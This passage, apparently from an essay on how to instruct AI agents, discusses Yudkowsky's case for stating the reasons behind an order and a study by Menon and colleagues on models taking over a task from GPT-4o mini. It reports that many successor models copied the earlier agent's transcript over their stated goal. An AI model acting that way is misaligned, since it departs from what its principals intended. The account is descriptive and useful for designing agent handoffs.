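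Adding "because we think she wants a harvest, though we aren't certain" to the order would have been enough. People often leave out such reasons because an unconditional order sounds firmer and a reason looks like a loophole. Yudkowsky argues that this is a mistake with AIs. Leaving out the reason doesn't make the AI more likely to do what its programmers meant, and it removes the information the AI would need to notice a bad result. It also leaves the AI unable to tell when the job is over. A contractor that knows only to mend the fence will keep mending it after the deer have gone, unless someone remembers to tell it to stop.

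Menon and colleagues compared two versions of their system prompt in runs where a model took over from GPT-4o mini. Only one version said explicitly that the model had to use the whole budget for its goal, including the shares it already held. GPT-5-mini consistently recovered with that sentence but struggled without it. The sentence made little or no difference for most of the other models.

Including the reason doesn't guarantee that a subagent will act on it. The models that took over from GPT-4o mini had the full goal in their instructions, and many still followed the example in the transcript. Menon and colleagues advise developers to watch closely what agents read when several work on a long task. A developer could also withhold the old transcript and give the new agent only the goal and the current state of the work. But if the earlier agent followed Yudkowsky's advice and recorded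 why it adopted each shortcut, the transcript may be the only place to find those reasons.
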